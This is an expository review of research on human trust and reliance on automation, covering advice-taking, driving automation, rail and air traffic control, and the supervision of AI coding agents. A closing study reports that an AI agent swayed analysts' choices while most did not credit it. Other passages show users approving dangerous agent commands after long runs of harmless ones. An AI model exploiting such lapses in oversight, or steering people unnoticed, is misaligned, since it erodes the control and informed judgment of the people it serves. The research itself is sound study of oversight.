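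People who are told that a machine is perfect may still doubt it. They have used devices that failed despite the manufacturer's promises, and participants in psychology experiments may suspect a trick. If missing an event would have serious consequences and checking takes a second, even a small doubt can justify a check. Someone who checks a perfect alarm in that situation has made a reasonable decision given what they know, although the check turns out to be unnecessary.

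### How often people accept correct advice

People's responses to correct advice from imperfect AI systems give some idea of how large u might be. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets in which people made yes-or-no judgments about skin lesions, colonoscopy images, deepfake videos, news headlines and other material. The AI systems were right 77% of the time overall. When correct advice contradicted people's own judgments, they adopted it only 34% of the time.

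Their formula for accuracy with an AI adviser reduces to h + (1 − h)u when the AI is always right, where h is the person's accuracy alone and u is how often they yield when they disagree with the AI. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone and yields in 34% of disagreements would be right in 86.8% of cases with a perfect adviser, a gain of 6.8 of the 20 percentage points available.

That is only an illustration, because people might follow advice more often if it came from a system with a perfect record. The advisers in these datasets also gave bad advice, and people rejected it 80% of the time when it contradicted a correct judgment. Out of every 100 cases, the AI correctly contradicted the person in about 21 and incorrectly in about 13. Based on the reported rates, people would have been right in 17 or 18 of these 34 disagreements, compared with 13 if they had always ignored the AI and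 21 if they had always followed it. Their reluctance to follow it therefore led to three or four fewer correct answers per 100 cases, a moderate loss.

In signal detection terms, people had a sensitivity (d') of about 0.43 in telling good advice from bad and a criterion of 0.63, which means they leaned towards rejecting advice. They could have improved by discriminating better or by accepting more advice. In one dataset, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time. People alone were right 51% of the time, hardly better than chance, yet Berger and colleagues found that they still took too little of its advice.

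Four of the datasets included versions of the task with explanations of the AI's reasoning. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern of these explanations improving discrimination or making people more willing to accept advice.

In one proposed arrangement, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person judges the case independently to decide between the two answers. This does not depend on anyone accepting advice. In the ten datasets, when the AI was correct, the second person sided with it in 71% of disagreements, about twice the rate at which people adopted correct advice that contradicted them. The second person was worse at rejecting the AI's answer when the AI was wrong, doing so in only 47% of disagreements. But correct AI answers were more common, and the arrangement was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets,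 by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

With a perfect AI and two people who each have an h of 0.80 and make unrelated errors, the arrangement would be right in 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80, or 96% of cases, far more than the 86.8% in the earlier example. However, it would require a second person in a fifth of cases and would still be less accurate than the AI alone. The arrangement makes sense when nobody can be sure that the AI is right, as is usual.

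### What a perfect machine hides about people's judgment

Researchers may choose error-free automation because it keeps an experiment simple. Any failure to follow it is then a mistake, and any improvement in team accuracy must come from people following it more. But one person might accept its answers after studying its record, another might accept them without reading them, and a third might check each one and find it correct. All three would make the same final decisions and so have the same accuracy.

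Scores designed to separate good reliance from bad do not help when the automation makes no errors. Relative self-reliance, for example, cannot be calculated because the automation never gives wrong advice. Researchers can measure how often people reject good advice (disuse) or check it needlessly, but not how often they would accept bad advice (misuse).

This can make a harmful design look like an improvement. Imagine that a company gives its AI adviser a more confident tone, and that people then yield more often whether or not the advice is right. For yes-or-no questions on which the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, accuracy is h + u(R − h). For a person with an h of 0.80, the results are

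| Share of disagreements in which the person yields | Accuracy with a perfect AI (R = 1) | Accuracy with a poor AI (R = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 34% | 86.8% | 76.6% |
| 60% | 92.0% | 74.0% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 70.0% |

The confident tone would look better in a test with the perfect AI, because it raises u from 34% to 60% in this example. With the poor AI, the same change would make people less accurate. The test with the perfect AI would therefore measure how persuasive the tone was, but not whether it helped people judge the advice.

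Recording whether people check the machine's output would separate blind from verified reliance, but it would not show whether people who skipped a check had good reason to. Asking people to estimate how often the machine is right would reveal some of their reasons. Researchers could also give different groups machines of different reliability, to see whether people rely less on the worse one. A common alternative is to add an error at the end of an otherwise faultless session, but this gives only one observation per person, and the result depends on how easy that error is to notice.

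### When a faultless run ends

Complacency here means monitoring a machine less than its chance of failure warrants. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic laboratory demonstration. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions that the automation detected stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

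After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was their only task, people caught these malfunctions very efficiently, and whether the automation's reliability was constant made no difference. Complacency therefore appeared when people also had other work. Relying on the automation gives them more time for that work but makes them less likely to notice when the automation fails.

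The automation missed some malfunctions throughout the experiment, so the results do not show what happens after a perfect run. A predictable record seems to be enough to produce complacency, even when the automation is poor, as it consistently was for some people in the constant group. This is perhaps because people settle into a routine for dividing their attention and are not prompted to revise it.

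Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, came closer to testing what happens when a faultless run ends, with 106 Volvo employees on a test track. Each sat at the wheel of a car that steered itself and kept its distance from the car ahead. After half an hour, the car ahead swerved, revealing a stationary object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag. Drivers had been able to glimpse the object earlier, on a bend. Once the car ahead swerved, they had about three seconds to avoid it.

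The researchers ran three experiments with increasingly thorough instructions. In the first, they told 30 drivers to supervise the car but gave them little information about its limits, and the car braked for the object by itself. Only one driver steered before the car braked. During the drive, 11 drivers looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the object appeared.

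In the other two experiments, the car did nothing to avoid the object, and 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit it. Sixteen of the 76 had read a manual that stressed their responsibility to intervene. Halfway through their drive, the car made an error and drifted out of its lane, and six of them did not steer it back. Five of the 16 later hit the object, a bag, so the earlier error had evidently not made all of them vigilant.

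The remaining 60 drivers had been taught, usually in a half-hour class, that the car could not detect objects on the road. They got reminders to watch the road, and half also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen of the 60 still crashed, nine with the hands-on-wheel reminders and seven without. The reminders kept most drivers' eyes on the road, and many of those who crashed were looking at the object.

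Lack of visual attention therefore cannot explain all the crashes. Many drivers expected the car to act, or realised too late that it would not. On a seven-point scale, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. The drivers gave these ratings after the event, so they may have been explaining their behaviour as much as reporting what they had felt. One driver reported trusting the car "because the car had acted error-free during the drive thus far."

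These drivers took half an hour of accurate steering as evidence that the car would also respond to objects in the road, though none had appeared. The car's perfect record was good evidence only that it could steer. Lee and See would call the drivers' inference a case of poor specificity. A similar mistake would be to assume that Space Navigator's agent would avoid collisions because it always chose the right planet.

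Victor and colleagues had no group who drove manually towards the same objects, so some of the 21 drivers might have crashed without automation. The traffic-free test track and the safety driver on board may also have made people more passive than they would be on a public road. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compared manual driving with Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but needs a human supervisor. With automation, drivers reacted to hazards later than when they drove manually, and had less time left before a collision.

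Even so, 55 of the 76 drivers on the test track avoided the object, so some drivers can still take over after a faultless half-hour. Whether continued supervision is worth the effort depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Suppose that the automation fails once in 10,000 hours, that only an attentive driver would prevent the resulting crash, and that a crash is as bad as 100,000 hours of tedious watching. Each hour of supervision then prevents, on average, as much harm as ten hours of watching would cause. A driver would need about 30,000 faultless hours to be reasonably sure that the failure rate was that low.

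## Reliance in real workplaces and in surveys

Most experiments last hours or days, and participants are usually using the automation for the first time. Railway signallers and air traffic controllers use the same automation for years, know their jobs well and are responsible for the results. But researchers who observe them cannot choose when the automation goes wrong, and often do not know which decision was right.

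### Railway signallers

On parts of the British rail network, Automated Route Setting (ARS) sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which train should go first when some are late. The signallers who supervise it rarely switch it off completely, but they often block it on one section of track or set a route themselves before it can. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict its decisions from experience.

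Researchers watched 21 signallers in four centres, observing three of the signallers twice, and noted every five seconds what they were doing. All had used ARS for at least five years. In 90-minute sessions, they spent an average of 48% of their time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. Individuals differed widely, with interventions taking up 1% to 19% of a session and quiet time 4% to 66%. The researchers observed each of eight workstations three times, always at the same time of day, when nearly the same trains were running. Traffic therefore explains little of the difference between signallers at the same workstation.

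Afterwards, the signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements about ARS, including "I trust ARS". Those who had intervened least at their workstation trusted it more than those who had intervened most, and were more likely to say that they understood how it worked. Trust was therefore related to reliance in a real job, as it had been in Muir and Moray's simulated plant. But signallers who monitored a lot gave much the same ratings, including for trust, as those who monitored little. All of them kept checking the screens, and nobody left the workstation for three minutes or more.

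The comparison rule fits these signallers less well. Most considered ARS less competent than themselves, yet a signaller chose to work without it in only one of the 24 sessions. They agreed that it performs well in normal conditions and strongly disagreed that it copes with disruption. They could therefore leave routine routes to ARS and intervene where they expected it to perform badly.

The evidence for a link with trust comes from 13 people and many statistical tests. The researchers compared 19 ratings across three activities, so about three of the 57 comparisons would be significant by chance, and nine were. One of the nine is odd because signallers who intervened least agreed more that ARS "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although it does not indicate which route it will set. Some signallers may have rated ARS favourably on everything. If so, the study cannot support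 the researchers' proposal that understanding matters more than reliability.

They also classed interventions as disuse without assessing whether they helped. Suppose a signaller sets a route early because ARS would have sent a slow train ahead of an express. Calling this disuse requires knowing how much delay ARS would have caused, and the intervention prevents anyone from finding out. A single session may also not be typical of a person. One signaller intervened far more on one day than on another, although the workstation was the same and trains were running smoothly both times.

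### Air traffic controllers

A conflict alert warns air traffic controllers that two aircraft are on course to come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 of these alerts from centres that handle aircraft en route between airports. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%.

Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that these controllers responded more slowly. The laboratory results on false alarms suggest that controllers at the worst centres would ignore true alerts or respond to them late, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. But controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. They were already watching the same aircraft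 on radar, so they could judge an alert without interrupting another task, unlike the students who had to stop tracking a target to read a gauge.

Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, found the same anticipation in 607 conflict alerts from en-route centres, approach control and towers. When controllers responded to a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. Unlike the staff at Buncefield, who relied on alarms to prompt them to act, these controllers did not treat the absence of an alert as a reason to wait.

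En-route controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts, and controllers elsewhere did not respond to 44%. None of these cases led to an operational error, such as aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow, so most of the inaction looks reasonable, though not necessarily safe. These percentages imply at least 267 unanswered alerts, and a sample of that size could contain no errors even if the true error rate were around 1%.

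Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary, almost twice the share that Wickens and colleagues classed as false. The figures are compatible, because a true alert is unnecessary if the controller has already dealt with the conflict. An alarm's positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are true, so it does not separate these unnecessary alerts from useful ones.

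The two teams nevertheless made opposite recommendations. Allendoerfer and colleagues want the US Federal Aviation Administration to make reducing unnecessary alerts a top priority, because these alerts interrupt controllers and may make them less responsive. Wickens and colleagues see no need for substantial changes to the alert algorithms. The radar data support their view that controllers were not ignoring true alerts, but do not show how much the interruptions disrupt controllers' work. The teams probably used some of the same data, since both studied five en-route centres and Wickens commented on the earlier analysis.

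Both samples include only situations in which an alert sounded, so they leave out conflicts that the system missed and conflicts that controllers resolved early enough to prevent an alert. Researchers therefore cannot use them to calculate the system's negative predictive value or how often controllers correctly took no action when no alert sounded. Wickens and colleagues do report that controllers relied more on the system when a conflict was difficult to visualise, but in this sample relying on the system can only mean waiting for an alert that eventually came. Lee and See's theory would predict greater reliance in hard cases, where controllers are presumably less sure of themselves, but not the study's other finding that controllers complied less with alerts about those same conflicts.

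### Drivers over several weeks

Field studies of driving can show how reliance changes as people get used to automation. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) had ten volunteers drive a Volvo whose Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. Drivers counted as disengaged if they handled electronic devices or took their hands off the wheel.

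After a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's article *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. People rarely do that when driving manually, so the large ratio doesn't necessarily mean they did it often. The increase over the month is more informative because it compares the same drivers using the same system. Growing trust would explain the increase, but so would boredom or learning that nothing happens when they let go.

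Drivers also adapt to the safeguards. In another month-long study, researchers followed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot, which reminds inattentive drivers to hold the wheel. The drivers learned to respond to reminders faster, so fewer reminders escalated. They also learned when they could do other things without triggering a reminder, so faster responses alone don't show that they had become more attentive.

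Takeovers are also hard to interpret. American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021) describes Massachusetts Institute of Technology research on Super Cruise, Cadillac's partial automation, in which drivers often took back control simply because they preferred to drive. Users of Tesla's systems have told researchers that they sometimes switch the automation off because passengers are uncomfortable or other road users are angry, or because its behaviour embarrasses them.

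These reasons have little to do with whether a driver trusts the car more than themselves. For someone who enjoys driving, the burden of manual work (w in the earlier formula) can be negative, so taking over can be worthwhile even if the car drives slightly better. A researcher who counts every takeover as a sign of distrust will underestimate how much such drivers trust the automation.

### Approving and interrupting AI agents

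An AI agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by editing files or running commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could have all actions approved automatically. They could also interrupt Claude Code during a turn, the period from when it starts working until it stops.

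| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

For automatic approval, newer users are those with fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users are those with about 750. For interruptions, newer users are those with around ten.

Experienced users more often approve all of the agent's actions in advance, which suggests they rely on it more, but they also interrupt it more often, which suggests they rely on it less. Both changes follow from a different way of supervising. Users who approve actions one at a time seldom need to interrupt because they can refuse a bad action, whereas users who have approved everything in advance have no other way to stop the agent.

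This change could account for the whole increase in interruptions. Suppose that users, whatever their experience, interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when approval is automatic. If the share of turns with automatic approval rises from a fifth to two-fifths, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, even though no user has become more watchful or less trusting.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also monitor actively and know better when to step in. To test this, researchers could compare new and experienced users with the same approval setting and similar tasks. Experienced users may interrupt more often only because they attempt harder work. They are also a selected group, since people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

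Many interruptions have nothing to do with distrust. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users had received enough help to continue on their own, and in 5% they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

The number of interventions also depends on how well the agent works. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff may have watched just as closely and found less to correct, or they may have watched less.

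Approvals are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action. Users may be approving carelessly, but if only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Plans give people more to disagree about, and reading one takes less effort than reviewing dozens of separate commands.

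To find out whether people read approval requests, researchers need to know which ones should be refused. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks in which one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own code, but the decline suggests that people learn to approve without looking after a long run of harmless requests.

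If the testers refused safe commands as often as ordinary users refuse requests (3%), their signal detection sensitivity (d') was about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. These values would mean that they were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and strongly inclined to approve. The calculation is only an illustration because it combines two different groups of people.

Automatic approval has since become less useful as a measure of reliance. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used an automated check by default, which blocks risky actions and lets others proceed. A session in which the user approves nothing may reflect this default rather than the user's trust. When the check blocks an action, Claude finds another way or asks the user, so a request to the user now works somewhat like an alert. Leaving the agent alone until it asks is close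 to no-alert reliance. But the usage figures do not show whether the user is watching the screen while waiting, or could have done the task without the agent.

### What people say about their own reliance

Researchers can use surveys to ask about trust and self-confidence, which usage logs do not record. In a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those with more self-confidence reported more.

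If critical thinking includes checking the AI's work, both results fit the tendencies that Lee and See describe. But the comparison rule is about the decision to use AI, and every example in the survey came from someone who had already made that decision. The survey therefore cannot show whether trust and self-confidence affected it. Task difficulty could also explain part of the pattern, since people have good reason to trust AI with easy tasks and little need to think hard about them.

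Respondents may also misremember how carefully they checked. Colombatto and colleagues could measure checking directly in their event-planning experiments because they had removed one important step from each AI-generated plan. Participants who took the AI's advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. Someone who read every line and improved the wording might sincerely report having thought critically, even though they missed the omitted step.

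Large surveys of software developers show widespread use of AI tools but low trust in them. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but only 33% trusted the accuracy of the tools' output and 46% distrusted it. A year earlier, fewer respondents used the tools or planned to (76%), but more trusted their accuracy (43%).

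Frequent use of AI is easier to reconcile with low trust if using a tool and relying on it are different things. A developer who constantly asks AI for code but tests every line relies on it little. Code is also fairly easy to test, so a tool that is often wrong can still save time. Frequent use may lower trust by exposing people to more mistakes. To measure reliance, a survey would have to ask how often developers accept code without reading or testing it, and many might not know.

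Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students while the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, which they criticised for making things up and being bad at mathematics, but they said they turned to AI more often. AI was always available ("If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one said), and it was private, whereas they were afraid of looking incompetent in front of a person.

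Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently in education, with trust depending on perceived competence and reliance on convenience and social comfort. Eight interviews can show that trust and reliance sometimes diverge, but not that they are unrelated. The students were also comparing AI with another person, whereas the comparison rule is about AI and oneself. A student stuck at two in the morning may trust AI less than a teaching assistant but more than their own unaided attempt, and the rule then predicts that they will use AI.

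In these interviews, reliance mostly means how often students consult AI, not whether they accept its answers. One student admitted using AI more than was probably wise, but said it was possible to check the answers privately. Only a record of what the students did with the answers would show how often they checked them.

People may not know how much a machine has influenced them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI coding agent. At each of four analytical decisions, two options were defensible, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The analysts did not know this. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. A rate of 86% would result if the agent determined 72% of the decisions and the analysts split evenly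 on the rest.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, and the analysts may have found its arguments convincing. Afterwards they remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A survey could have recorded these analysts' choices correctly and still missed most of the agent's influence.
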